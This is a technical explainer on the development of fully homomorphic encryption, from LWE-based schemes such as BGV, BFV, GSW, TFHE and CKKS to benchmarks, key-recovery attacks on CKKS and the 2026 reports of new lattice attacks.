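A second generation of schemes, beginning in 2011, eliminated squashing and slowed the growth of the noise. Halevi explains that in the first generation, evaluating a polynomial of degree d multiplied the noise's bit length by about d. The new techniques reduced that factor to roughly the logarithm of d, so for a polynomial of degree 1,000 it fell from about 1,000 to about 10.

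### Equations with small errors

The new schemes rest on learning with errors (LWE), a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to solve a system of linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* gives an example with two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3. School algebra can recover both from the exact equations 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14. If the right-hand sides change to 14 and 13, the same method gives a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. Trial and error would still find two small numbers, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns, and elimination magnifies the errors until they hide the answer.

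In the general problem, the secret s is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e (mod q),

where ⟨a, s⟩ is a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ and e is a small random error. The search version of LWE is to find s. The decision version, which encryption relies on, is to tell such samples from pairs in which b is simply random. Regev proved that an efficient method for random instances of LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice of dimension n, including the hardest ones. The sparse subset sum assumption behind squashing had no comparable support.

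To encrypt a bit m, the sender doubles the error and adds the bit, so that b = ⟨a, s⟩ + 2e + m. Suppose q is 101, s is (2, 3) and a is (40, 25). Then ⟨a, s⟩ is 155, or 54 modulo 101. With e = −3, the bit 1 becomes b = 54 − 6 + 1 = 49. The key-holder computes 49 − 54 = −5, which is odd, so the bit is 1. As in the whole-number scheme, decryption works as long as the noise, 2e + m, stays between −q/2 and q/2.

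Ring-LWE, which Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Regev introduced in 2010, replaces the lists with polynomials. Each of a, s and e has n coefficients, where n is usually a power of two, and xⁿ is replaced by −1. With n = 4, x(1 + 2x³) = x + 2x⁴ = −2 + x. A single sample b = a·s + e gives n noisy equations, one for each coefficient of b, and each equation involves every coefficient of s. For 1,024 equations in 1,024 unknowns, Ring-LWE needs 1,024 random numbers instead of the over a million needed in plain LWE, because each equation uses the same numbers, shifted by one place and with some signs changed. Fast Fourier techniques also reduce the multiplication from about n² steps to about n log n.

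The repetition that reduces this work also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. The worst-case guarantee is narrower too, since it covers only ideal lattices.

### Bootstrapping without squashing

In 2011 Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan built fully homomorphic encryption on plain LWE. Decryption computes b − ⟨a, s⟩, a linear expression in the secret key, and the product of two linear expressions is quadratic. When the secret is a single number s, the product is

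(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The value of this expression is the product of the two noises, and its parity is the product of the two bits, so the answer is right. But the ciphertext now has three numbers, while each input had two. For a secret of 1,000 numbers, the ciphertext needs a coefficient for every product sᵢsⱼ and grows from 1,001 numbers to 501,501. Another multiplication would roughly square the length again.

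Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan used relinearisation to turn the quadratic expression back into a linear one. The key-holder encrypts each product sᵢsⱼ under a second secret key t and publishes the results. Each encryption gives a linear expression in t that approximately equals sᵢsⱼ, so the server can substitute it wherever sᵢsⱼ appears. The result is a ciphertext of 1,001 numbers under t. Coefficients such as a₁a₂ can be nearly as large as q, and multiplying an encryption by one of them would make its error too large for correct decryption. The key-holder therefore also encrypts 2sᵢsⱼ, 4sᵢsⱼ and so on, and the server writes each coefficient in binary and adds the encryptions that match its 1 bits.

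These published encryptions are evaluation keys. With 1,000 secret numbers and a 200-bit modulus, the keys for one level of multiplication would take about 2.5 terabytes if written out in full. Under Ring-LWE, the secret is a single polynomial s, so the only product to replace is s², and its key takes about 10 megabytes.

Relinearisation controls the length of the ciphertext but not the noise, which still squares with each multiplication. In Gentry's setting, making room for more noise also made decryption more complex, so he used squashing. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan avoided this problem with dimension–modulus reduction. Just before bootstrapping, the server converts the ciphertext into one with a far smaller dimension k and modulus p. It multiplies every number in the ciphertext by p/q, rounds the results, and uses another set of published encryptions to move from the long key to a short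 one.

The small ciphertext has almost no room left for noise, but the server only needs to decrypt it under encryption. The complexity of that decryption depends on k and p, not on the n and q of the large scheme. The designer can therefore fix k and p for security and increase n and q until the large scheme can evaluate the small scheme's decryption circuit. This method needs no hint about the secret key, so it removes the sparse subset sum assumption. The levelled scheme relies only on LWE, though removing the depth limit still requires assuming circular security.

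### Keeping the noise small

Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan then applied the same scaling after every multiplication. In their scheme, BGV, the server divides both the ciphertext and the modulus by a fixed factor, which reduces the noise by about the same factor. Multiplication squares the noise, so keeping the noise small slows its growth, even though the scaling leaves the ratio of noise to modulus unchanged.

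Suppose fresh ciphertexts have 10 bits of noise, the modulus has 200 bits, and the server squares a ciphertext repeatedly. If the modulus stays fixed, the noise doubles in length with each squaring. With modulus switching, the server divides by 2¹⁰ after each squaring, which returns the noise to 10 bits and shortens the modulus by 10 bits. All figures in the table are in bits.

| Multiplications in a row | Noise with a fixed 200-bit modulus | Noise after switching | Modulus after switching |
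|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 190 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 180 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 170 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | 320 (decryption fails) | 10 | 150 |
| 18 | – | 10 | 20 |

A nineteenth multiplication brings the noise up to the size of the remaining modulus, so modulus switching allows about 19 levels instead of 4. The advantage grows with the length of the modulus, since doubling it to 400 bits would add one level without switching and about 20 with it.

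Switching requires no secret information. It rounds the scaled numbers to whole numbers of the right parity, and decryption multiplies the rounding errors by the secret key. The key must therefore consist of small numbers, such as −1, 0 and 1. Even then, the rounding errors keep the noise from falling below a certain level.

Each additional level still adds work. A larger modulus relative to the noise makes LWE easier to solve, so a designer who lengthens the modulus must also raise the dimension. For 128-bit security, parameter tables published in 2018 by a consortium of companies and universities allow a 218-bit modulus at degree 8,192 and a 438-bit modulus at degree 16,384. Deeper circuits thus need longer polynomials with longer coefficients. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the work per gate in levelled BGV is about λL³ for a circuit of depth L. With bootstrapping it is about λ² at any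 depth. For λ = 128, levelled BGV comes to 128,000 at depth 10 and 8.2 million at depth 40, and BGV with bootstrapping comes to 16,384. Stehlé and Steinfeld's version of Gentry's scheme, at λ³·⁵, comes to 24 million. Constants could change the ranking, but the formulas show why bootstrapping, which Gentry needed at every gate, could now be reserved for deep circuits.

In 2012 Brakerski found a way to avoid the chain of shrinking moduli, and Junfeng Fan and Frederik Vercauteren adapted it to Ring-LWE. Their scheme, BFV, places the message in the leading digits rather than the parity. In Naru News' example, which uses this kind of encoding, the true value of 4a + b is 11, so 12 (off by 1) stands for the bit 0 and 17 (off by 6) for the bit 1.

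With a modulus of 1,000, BFV would represent the bit 1 as 500 plus noise. Multiplying 507 by 505 gives 256,035, which the server scales by 2/1,000 to get 512, again 500 plus noise. The noises of 7 and 5 have become 12, where BGV would have produced 35 before switching. In the full scheme, reduction modulo q adds further terms, so each multiplication increases the noise by a factor that depends on the degree and the secret key. Because this factor does not depend on the existing noise, the number of levels grows in proportion to the length of the modulus, as in BGV. BFV is simpler to program because the modulus never changes, but BGV's arithmetic gets faster towards the end of a computation, when the numbers are shorter.

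### Many values in one ciphertext

A Ring-LWE plaintext is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, so a ciphertext that holds a single bit wastes nearly all of its capacity. Smart and Vercauteren showed how to store many separate values in that one polynomial. Their method relies on the Chinese remainder theorem. In the familiar case of whole numbers, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders on division by 3 and 5. For polynomials, the values at certain points take the place of the remainders.

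Take n = 2, so that x² = −1, and let plaintext coefficients be numbers modulo 17. The equation x² = −1 has two solutions modulo 17, namely 4 and 13. A plaintext polynomial is therefore determined by its values at 4 and 13, and these two values are its slots. The polynomial 4 + 4x holds the values 3 and 5, since 4 + 16 = 20 and 4 + 52 = 56, which leave 3 and 5 on division by 17. The polynomial 11 + 2x holds 2 and 3. Their product is

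(4 + 4x)(11 + 2x) = 44 + 52x + 8x² = 36 + 52x,

which is 2 + x modulo 17. At 4 and 13 this takes the values 6 and 15, the products of 3 with 2 and of 5 with 3. One multiplication has multiplied both pairs. With degree 8,192 and coefficients modulo 65,537, one ciphertext has 8,192 slots, and an addition or multiplication acts on all of them in about the time it would take for one.

Most programs also need to combine values from different slots. Replacing x by −x in 4 + 4x gives 4 − 4x, whose values at 4 and 13 are 5 and 3, so the substitution swaps the slots. The server can make the same substitution in a ciphertext. The result is encrypted under the key s(−x) instead of s(x), so the server uses another evaluation key to convert it back to s(x). In larger rings, similar substitutions rotate the slots. To move only some of the values, the server multiplies by a plaintext mask of ones and zeros.

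The number of slots depends on how the polynomial xⁿ + 1 factors modulo the plaintext modulus. When n is a power of two, xⁿ + 1 equals (x + 1)ⁿ modulo 2, which provides no separate slots. Schemes that pack bits into slots therefore use other cyclotomic polynomials.

### What polylogarithmic overhead means

In 2012 Gentry, Halevi and Smart used packing to prove that a circuit of t gates can be evaluated under encryption in time t·polylog(λ). The overhead per gate is then at most a constant times a fixed power of log λ, whereas earlier bounds were powers of λ itself.

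Gentry, Halevi and Smart's construction sorts the gates at each level of the circuit into batches of additions and multiplications, and performs each batch with one operation on packed ciphertexts. The outputs of one level are rarely in the right slots for the next, so the server has to rearrange them. A general permutation of ℓ slots could require ℓ different rotations, which would cancel the benefit of packing. They instead used the Beneš network, a design from telephone switching that builds any permutation from about 2 log₂ ℓ layers, or 19 layers for 1,024 slots. In each layer, values either stay in place or move by one fixed distance, which takes a few rotations and masks.

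The theorem applies only to wide circuits, averaging at least about λ gates per level, which have enough parallel work to fill the slots. A long chain of dependent steps on one number does not benefit. The result also assumes that Ring-LWE is hard when the modulus is large compared with the noise, and removing the depth limit still requires assuming circular security.

Like Gentry's polynomial bound, this one leaves the exponent and the constant unspecified. At λ = 128, log₂ λ is 7, so its square is 49, its fifth power is 16,807 and its eighth power is about 5.8 million. All of these powers are polylogarithmic in λ. So is a million times log² λ, which is 49 million at λ = 128 and 64 million at λ = 256. The theorem implies that the overhead would rise only slowly if users demanded ever more security, whereas λ³·⁵ rises elevenfold each time λ doubles. But most users keep λ near 128, and the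 theorem does not limit the overhead at any fixed λ.

### Encrypting AES under encryption

In 2012, the same three researchers measured the overhead of running the AES cipher homomorphically. AES was already a common benchmark for secure computation, and running it homomorphically can spare a client from uploading homomorphic ciphertexts of its data. The client instead sends the data encrypted with AES, which hardly lengthens it, along with a homomorphic encryption of the AES key. The server then runs AES decryption homomorphically to produce homomorphic ciphertexts of the data.

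AES-128 processes blocks of 16 bytes in ten rounds. The only step in a round that requires multiplying encrypted values together replaces each byte x with x²⁵⁴, using a special arithmetic on the 256 possible bytes. Squaring in this arithmetic takes the server as little work as rotating the slots. The server can compute x³ as x·x² and square that twice to get x¹². Multiplying x¹² by x² gives x¹⁴, and multiplying it by x³ gives x¹⁵. Four more squarings turn x¹⁵ into x²⁴⁰, and x²⁴⁰·x¹⁴ is x²⁵⁴. Besides the squarings, this takes four multiplications, at most three of them in a row, so the ten rounds have a depth of about 30. Modulus switching made this depth manageable without bootstrapping.

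Gentry, Halevi and Smart published an updated implementation in 2015, built on HElib, a software library whose design had developed from their first implementation.

| Implementation | Blocks processed together | Total time | Time per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, whole blocks in one ciphertext | 54 | 36 hours | 40 minutes |
| 2012, blocks spread over 16 ciphertexts | 720 | 2½ days | 5 minutes |
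| 2015, without bootstrapping | 120 | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 2015, with bootstrapping | 180 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

The 2012 program needed a large-memory machine, while the 2015 one ran on a small laptop with 3 or 4 GB. Both used BGV, so the 540-fold reduction in total time between the first and third rows came largely from better software and parameters. The bootstrapped version is slower, but its output can be used for further computation. Without bootstrapping, AES uses up nearly all the levels, leaving too few for the server to go on and analyse the data.

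Someone with only one block to encrypt still waits 4 minutes. An ordinary processor without special AES instructions takes roughly 200 clock cycles per block, or a tenth of a microsecond at 2 GHz. The 2015 program was therefore about 20 million times slower in throughput and over 2 billion times slower in latency, three years after the proof of polylogarithmic overhead.

### The price of structured lattices

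Packing and fast multiplication both depend on the polynomial structure of Ring-LWE, which the best practical attacks barely used until 2026. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), an internal research version of its Claude model found the results. The most important is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, which underlie a generalisation of Ring-LWE. In this generalisation the secret is a list of k polynomials of degree n, where k is the rank, and Ring-LWE is the case k = 1.

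In power-of-two cyclotomic rings, where xⁿ = −1 and n is a power of two, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n), when the rank is fixed. Since n^(log₂ n) equals 2 to the power (log₂ n)², doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 increases the exponent from 196 to 225, whereas the exponent of an exponential-time attack would double. The O notation omits a constant that multiplies these exponents and is very large here.

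The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers to whom Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier, assessed the attack against two NIST standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest parameter sets. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. CIRG called the scale of the new attack "galactic", but expects others to improve the attack soon. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) likewise describes the running times as longer than the life of the galaxy. It also estimates that the algorithms need billions of error-corrected qubits, while existing quantum computers have thousands of qubits of any kind.

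These estimates are for the NIST standards, and there was no known public estimate for FHE parameters in the first days of December 2026. ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix the degree at 256 and reach higher security by raising the rank. Most Ring-LWE schemes for FHE have rank one and degrees in the thousands or tens of thousands, and their designers increase the degree when they want more security or more depth. CIRG points out that the algorithm's speed-up takes effect as the degree grows, so increasing the degree is also the change that helps the algorithm most.

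This doesn't necessarily mean that FHE is closer to being broken, because at the constants CIRG's estimate implies, a larger degree still makes the attack require more computation in absolute terms. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warns that the modulus, the size of the errors and the rank all have an outsized effect on whether such an attack succeeds. An FHE modulus can run to hundreds of bits, while ML-KEM's has 12, so the figures for the standards are weak evidence for or against FHE's security. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and co-founder of Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption, advises builders in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) to choose parameters large enough to withstand attacks that AI improves. For an FHE scheme of rank one, that normally means a higher degree, but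 a higher degree gives much less protection against a quasi-polynomial attack than designers had assumed.

Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, but CIRG mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time. These build on OpenAI's refutation, announced on 26 October 2026, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applies that result to Ring-LWE in power-of-two rings, mainly for binary secrets and errors in a narrow range. The exponent shrinks only by a factor of about the square root of a logarithm, which is around 4 for problems of FHE size if constants are ignored. Smart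 gives no concrete size at which the attack would overtake existing ones. That size is likely to be absurdly large, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the underlying algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

The November papers somewhat strengthened the case that unstructured lattices are secure. Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on them, and CIRG regards this, together with other theorems in the papers, as meaningful evidence for their security. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from \(n+o(n)\) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm for plain LWE whose exponent is proportional to n/ln ln n. One setting it covers combines moderate errors with a quasi-polynomial modulus, the type that bootstrapped BGV needs. The practical effect is slight, because ln ln n is below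 2 when n is 1,000.

FHE could fall back on plain LWE, since Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan's 2011 scheme does not need a ring. CIRG says that cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices are less efficient, but does not discuss FHE. The way FHE schemes work suggests that the move would lose much of the efficiency gained since 2011. Multiplication could no longer be sped up with the fast Fourier transform, and the evaluation keys in the earlier example would grow from 10 megabytes to 2.5 terabytes per level. Packing would still be possible, since Brakerski, Gentry and Halevi showed in 2013 how to pack values under plain LWE, but its asymptotic efficiency would be worse than in the ring version.

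A compromise would be to lower the degree and raise the rank, as ML-KEM does. The running time of Anthropic's algorithm, n to the power poly(k)·log n, grows steeply with the rank k. BGV also works at higher rank, but each ciphertext would have fewer slots, and relinearisation would have to replace k(k+1)/2 products of secret polynomials instead of one.

CIRG also suggested combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which suits key exchange better than FHE. Browsers already combine a lattice-based key exchange with an older one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. An FHE server has to compute on the encrypted data, so with two layers of encryption it would have to run every operation through both.

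## 2013 to 2018: faster bootstrapping and approximate arithmetic

Packing and modulus switching reduced how often bootstrapping was needed, but each bootstrapping was still slow. In 2014 Ducas and Micciancio wrote in *FHEW* that it took about six minutes in HElib, the best implementation they knew of. Over the next few years cryptographers developed two alternatives. The FHEW and TFHE schemes refresh a single bit in a fraction of a second. CKKS accepts approximate results in exchange for fast arithmetic on thousands of real numbers at once.

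### A matrix for each bit

FHEW and TFHE build on a 2013 scheme, GSW, which Gentry, Sahai and Waters, in *Homomorphic Encryption from Learning with Errors*, designed to avoid relinearisation. A GSW ciphertext is a square matrix C, and the secret key is a vector v such that

C·v = μ·v + e,

where μ is the message and e is a list of small errors. A vector that a matrix only stretches is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the stretching factor is the eigenvalue. The key is thus an approximate eigenvector of every ciphertext, with the message as its eigenvalue. To decrypt, the key-holder multiplies one row of C by v, divides by the matching entry of v and rounds.

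Suppose v is (40, 41). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) turns v into (81, 81), which is 2v plus an error of (1, −1), so it encrypts 2. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) turns v into (122, 121), which is 3v plus an error of (2, −2), so it encrypts 3. Their product has a 3 in every position and turns v into (243, 243). 243/40 is 6.075, which rounds to 6, so the product decrypts to 6. Real ciphertexts are far larger matrices of numbers modulo q, and finding v means solving LWE.

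The product is a matrix of the same size as its factors, so the server has nothing to relinearise. Its error comes from the equation

C₁C₂v = μ₁μ₂v + μ₂e₁ + C₁e₂.

The first error, e₁, is multiplied only by a message, so it does not grow if messages are 0 or 1. The second, e₂, is multiplied by a matrix whose entries could be nearly as large as q. Gentry and colleagues therefore write every entry in binary, so that C contains only zeros and ones, and build the powers of two into the key. For example, an entry of 13 that would have multiplied s becomes four bits that select s, 4s and 8s, which add up to 13s, so C·v stays the same. With N columns, each level of multiplication then increases the error by a factor of at most N + 1, instead of squaring it.

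Because of the two error terms, the order of a long product also matters. With N = 1,000 and errors of up to 10 in fresh ciphertexts, a server that keeps the running product on the right can multiply its accumulated error by 1,000 at each step, bringing it to as much as 10³¹ after ten steps. If the server keeps the running product on the left, the matrix multiplies the fresh error instead, so each step adds at most 10,000. The error is then at most about 100,000 after ten steps and 10 million after a thousand. According to an online guide by the security company certSIGN, Jacob Alperin-Sheriff and Chris Peikert used this asymmetry to build a very efficient bootstrapping method.

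GSW was not a fast scheme. With 1,000 secret numbers and a 30-bit modulus, the matrix encrypting a single bit is about 113 MB. Gentry and colleagues wrote that even a ring version would be slower than the best existing ring schemes by logarithmic factors. Halevi describes this third generation as generally somewhat less efficient than the second, though it can rest on weaker assumptions. FHEW and TFHE avoid this problem by using ring versions of GSW only inside the refresh and keeping the data in small LWE ciphertexts.

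### Refreshing a bit by rotating a polynomial

Decrypting an LWE ciphertext (a, b) means computing b − a₁s₁ − … − aₙsₙ modulo q and checking which half of the range the result falls in. Because GSW handles long products well, Ducas and Micciancio, following a suggestion by Alperin-Sheriff and Peikert, turned this long sum into a product by moving it into the exponent of a polynomial variable.

In a ring where Xᴺ = −1, multiplying a polynomial by X moves each coefficient up one place, and the last one returns to the front with its sign changed. After 2N multiplications, the polynomial returns to its original form. Multiplying powers of X adds their exponents, as in X³·X⁵ = X⁸, and the exponents wrap around at 2N. If the server scales the ciphertext so that its modulus is also 2N, it can do the arithmetic of decryption by multiplying powers of X.

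Chillotti, Gama and colleagues, in *TFHE*, carry out the refresh as follows:

1. The server starts with a public polynomial T and multiplies it by X⁻ᵇ.
2. For each bit sᵢ of the secret key, it has a GSW encryption of that bit. It prepares a copy of the current polynomial rotated by aᵢ places, and uses the encrypted bit to select the rotated copy if sᵢ is 1 and the unrotated one if sᵢ is 0.
3. After all n key bits, it has multiplied T by X⁻ᵏ, where k is b − ⟨a, s⟩. The server does not know k, because it never learns which copies it selected.
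4. It extracts the constant coefficient of the result as an LWE ciphertext and converts this back to the original key.

With N = 8, the dial has 16 positions. Let the bit 0 be at position 4 and the bit 1 at position 12, each with noise of up to 3 in either direction, and let all eight coefficients of T be 1. A 0 then gives a k between 1 and 7, and the rotation makes the constant term 1. A 1 gives a k between 9 and 15, which makes the constant term −1. The result depends only on the bit, so the old noise is gone. The encrypted key bits introduce new noise, but because of GSW's asymmetry, their n contributions add rather than multiply.

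FHEW also reduced the computation needed for the gate itself. It represents the bits 0 and 1 by 0 and a quarter of the modulus, so the sum of two encrypted bits is zero, a quarter or half of the modulus. NAND is 0 only when the sum is half the modulus, and the refresh can test for that, so a NAND gate is an addition followed by a refresh. Gentry's square-root limit on the noise applied because a multiplication followed the refresh. When an addition follows instead, the noise can be as large as a sixteenth of the modulus, which makes the refresh much easier to design.

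### Looking up a table during the refresh

The server can replace the 1s in T with the values of a function, which lets it refresh a ciphertext and apply the function in one step. Cryptographers now call this programmable bootstrapping. If N = 16, for example, the numbers 0 to 3 can occupy four positions each in the first half of the dial. To subtract 1 from a number and replace any negative result with 0, much as the ReLU function does in neural networks, the server fills T with eight 0s, four 1s and four 2s. A noisy encryption of 3 at position 13 then brings a 2 to the constant place. The numbers stay in the first half of the dial because the second half returns the same table with the signs reversed.

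Ducas and Micciancio sketched this possibility at the end of their paper. Their example was a gate that adds three bits and returns both the sum and the carry in a single refresh, instead of the five that binary gates would need. They also noted that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of input bits. A polynomial with 1,024 coefficients has room for at most 1,024 table entries, enough for a 10-bit input only if there is no noise. Each entry has to be repeated to absorb noise, so practical tables are smaller, and longer numbers have to be split into digits.

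### From 690 to 13 milliseconds

Ducas and Micciancio's program computed a NAND gate and refreshed the result in 0.69 seconds on one core of a 3 GHz Intel processor, using 2.2 GB of memory. They estimated roughly 100 bits of security but called their analysis preliminary. The chance of a wrong result was at most 2⁻³¹ per gate.

Chillotti and colleagues reduced the time to 13 milliseconds on one core of a 2.9 GHz Intel i7-4910MQ laptop processor. FHEW kept the rotating polynomial in a full GSW ciphertext, but TFHE keeps it in an ordinary Ring-LWE ciphertext, which is smaller and quicker to multiply. FHEW also stored a separate encryption for every value that each digit of aᵢ might take. TFHE instead selects between two copies, which shrinks the bootstrapping key from 1 GB to 16 MB. Micciancio and Polyakov (2021), in *Bootstrapping in FHEW-like Cryptosystems*, point out that TFHE also relied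 on somewhat stronger assumptions, including secret keys made up only of zeros and ones.

The 13-millisecond parameters had 159 bits of security under the attack model that Chillotti and colleagues first used. Newer models give lower estimates, and the team later recommended keys of 612 bits instead of 500 for 128-bit security, which adds about a fifth to the number of rotation steps. But newer processors ran the original parameters in 7 to 10 milliseconds.

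A million gates at 13 milliseconds each take 3.6 hours, compared with 57 years at Gentry and Halevi's large setting. Chillotti and colleagues ran random circuits of that size, more than 10,000 gates deep, and the noise stayed at the level their formulas predicted. They estimated that bootstrapped bit operations were still about a billion times slower than ordinary ones. Thirteen milliseconds is about 38 million clock cycles, and an ordinary processor can operate on 64 bits at once in each cycle.

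### Noise as rounding error

Much of the data people want to process consists of measurements, for which a result correct to a few digits is enough. BGV and BFV are badly suited to this because they compute exactly. Each multiplication lengthens the numbers, and dropping the unneeded digits under encryption takes about as much work as bootstrapping.

In 2017 Cheon, Kim and colleagues proposed CKKS, named after the initials of its four inventors, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*. Decryption returns m + e, the message with the noise still in it, and the user accepts e as one more rounding error. Before encryption, the user multiplies each number by a scale factor so that the noise doesn't damage the important digits.

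With a scale factor of 1,000, the number 3.142 becomes 3,142, and noise of 3 makes it 3,145. The number 2.718 becomes 2,718, and noise of −2 makes it 2,716. The product of the two noisy values is 8,541,820, at a scale of a million. The server then rescales, dividing the ciphertext and its modulus by 1,000, and gets 8,542, which stands for 8.542. The true product is 8.540 to three decimal places. Without rescaling, the scale would be 10¹² after a second level of multiplication and 10²⁴ after a third. Rescaling keeps it at 1,000 and takes three digits off the modulus per level.

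Rescaling is nearly the same operation as BGV's modulus switching, except that it shrinks the message as well as the noise. Cheon and colleagues proved that a product loses at most one more bit of precision than it would in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

CKKS also packs up to N/2 real or complex numbers into one ciphertext. It can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate other functions with polynomials. On a 2.9 GHz Intel Core i5, Cheon and colleagues evaluated a degree-seven approximation of the logistic function, which is common in disease prediction. It took under 0.79 seconds for a whole ciphertext, or 0.19 milliseconds per number. Two earlier programs that handled one number at a time took 30 seconds and 1.8 seconds. The parameters in the CKKS test offered only 80 bits of security, well below today's usual 128.

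### Bootstrapping with a sine wave

Each rescaling shrinks the modulus, so after a fixed number of levels CKKS also has to bootstrap. Cheon, Han and colleagues showed how in *Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2018). When the modulus has shrunk to q, the server reinterprets the ciphertext as having a much larger modulus. Decryption then no longer removes multiples of q, so the ciphertext encrypts t = m + qI, where I is a small unknown integer. To get back to an encryption of m, the server has to reduce t modulo q under encryption.

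A graph of that reduction is a sawtooth, which rises steadily and drops at regular intervals. Polynomials follow sudden drops badly, but they approximate a sine wave well, and near each multiple of q the sawtooth and a suitable sine wave almost coincide:

m ≈ (q/2π)·sin(2πt/q).

For q = 1,000, m = 20 and I = 3, t is 3,020 and the formula gives 19.95. For m = 100 it gives 93.5, so the message must be small compared with q.

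A direct polynomial approximation over the whole range of t would need a very high degree. The server instead divides the angle by a power of two, approximates the complex exponential of this smaller angle with a degree-seven polynomial, and squares the result repeatedly. Each squaring doubles the angle, and when it is back to its original size, the imaginary part of the result is the sine. Since the method acts on values in slots, the server must move the encrypted polynomial's coefficients into slots beforehand and back afterwards. In 2018 these moves took most of the running time.

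Refreshing a ciphertext that held 128 numbers, with 12 bits of precision, took 139.8 seconds on one thread of a 2.1 GHz Xeon, again at 80-bit security. The refresh makes room for more multiplications but cannot restore digits that earlier steps have lost. The lost precision matters less in procedures such as gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, because later steps compensate for small errors in earlier ones.

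### How shared results reveal the key

CKKS is semantically secure if Ring-LWE is hard. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that semantic security is not enough if anyone besides the key-holder sees decrypted results.

If the secret key is a single number, s = 7, and the modulus is 1,009, a ciphertext with a = 123, message 50 and noise 2 has b = 123 × 7 + 50 + 2 = 913. CKKS decrypts it to 52, the message plus the noise. An observer who has the ciphertext and this result can subtract 52 from 913 to get 861, which is exactly 123s, so s is 7. An exact scheme would remove the noise and return 50, leaving the observer with 863, which is 123s plus an unknown error, and finding s would still mean solving the LWE problem. In the ring version, one ciphertext and its full decrypted result give as many exact equations as the key has coefficients.

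Li and Micciancio attacked the main open-source libraries that offered CKKS, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib, during computations of means, variances and logistic functions. They recovered the keys within seconds, without tampering with anything. The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, but the definition of security was too weak, because the adversary in the semantic security game never sees a decrypted result. This makes no difference for an exact scheme, since an adversary who knows the inputs and the function can work out the result. Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the adversary does see decrypted results.

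A client who sends encrypted data to a server and keeps the answer private is not at risk. Li and Micciancio give an example of a system that is, in which hospitals pool encrypted patient records and let researchers request statistics. A researcher who also had access to the ciphertexts could recover the key from one harmless average and read every record. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by the maintainers of the widely used OpenFHE library, describes a similar danger when several companies train a model on their joint data and each receives the result.

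The libraries soon added countermeasures, but without a proof that these were sufficient. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* that it is enough for the key-holder to add Gaussian noise to each result before sharing it. The noise must be large enough to hide the worst error the computation could have produced. Adjusting the noise to the actual error in each ciphertext would save precision, but they found attacks on that approach.

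The proof requires about 75 bits of noise at a uniform 128-bit standard, or about 45 bits if the user accepts a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance that an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds. Li and colleagues also proved that much less noise would be insecure. Someone who wants 20 correct bits after adding 45 bits of noise has to carry at least 65 bits through the computation, which uses up the modulus faster. The added noise therefore reduces CKKS's advantage whenever users share results. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) still saw a lot of confusion about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application.

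According to *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), a Black Alps conference talk, the attack extends to all mainstream lattice-based schemes, including exact ones. Real parameters allow rare decryption failures, such as the 2⁻³¹ probability per gate in FHEW, whereas the argument that exact schemes are safe assumes that decryption never fails. An observer who sees a wrong answer learns that the noise, which depends on the key, has crossed the threshold.

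### One comparison, or four thousand products

TFHE is well suited to comparing two numbers. To test whether one 32-bit number is greater than another, the server goes through the bits from lowest to highest. Wherever the two numbers' bits differ, it replaces its provisional answer with the first number's bit. Each bit requires an XOR gate (13 milliseconds) and a selection gate (26 milliseconds), so the full comparison takes 1.25 seconds and gives an exact answer.

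CKKS has to approximate the comparison with a polynomial. One method takes the difference x between the two numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and repeatedly replaces x with (3x − x³)/2, which moves it towards 1 or −1. A difference of 0.1 reaches 0.998 after eight rounds, which use about 16 levels of multiplication. A difference of 0.001 takes about twelve more rounds. The server can compare thousands of pairs at once, but nearly equal numbers still require many rounds.

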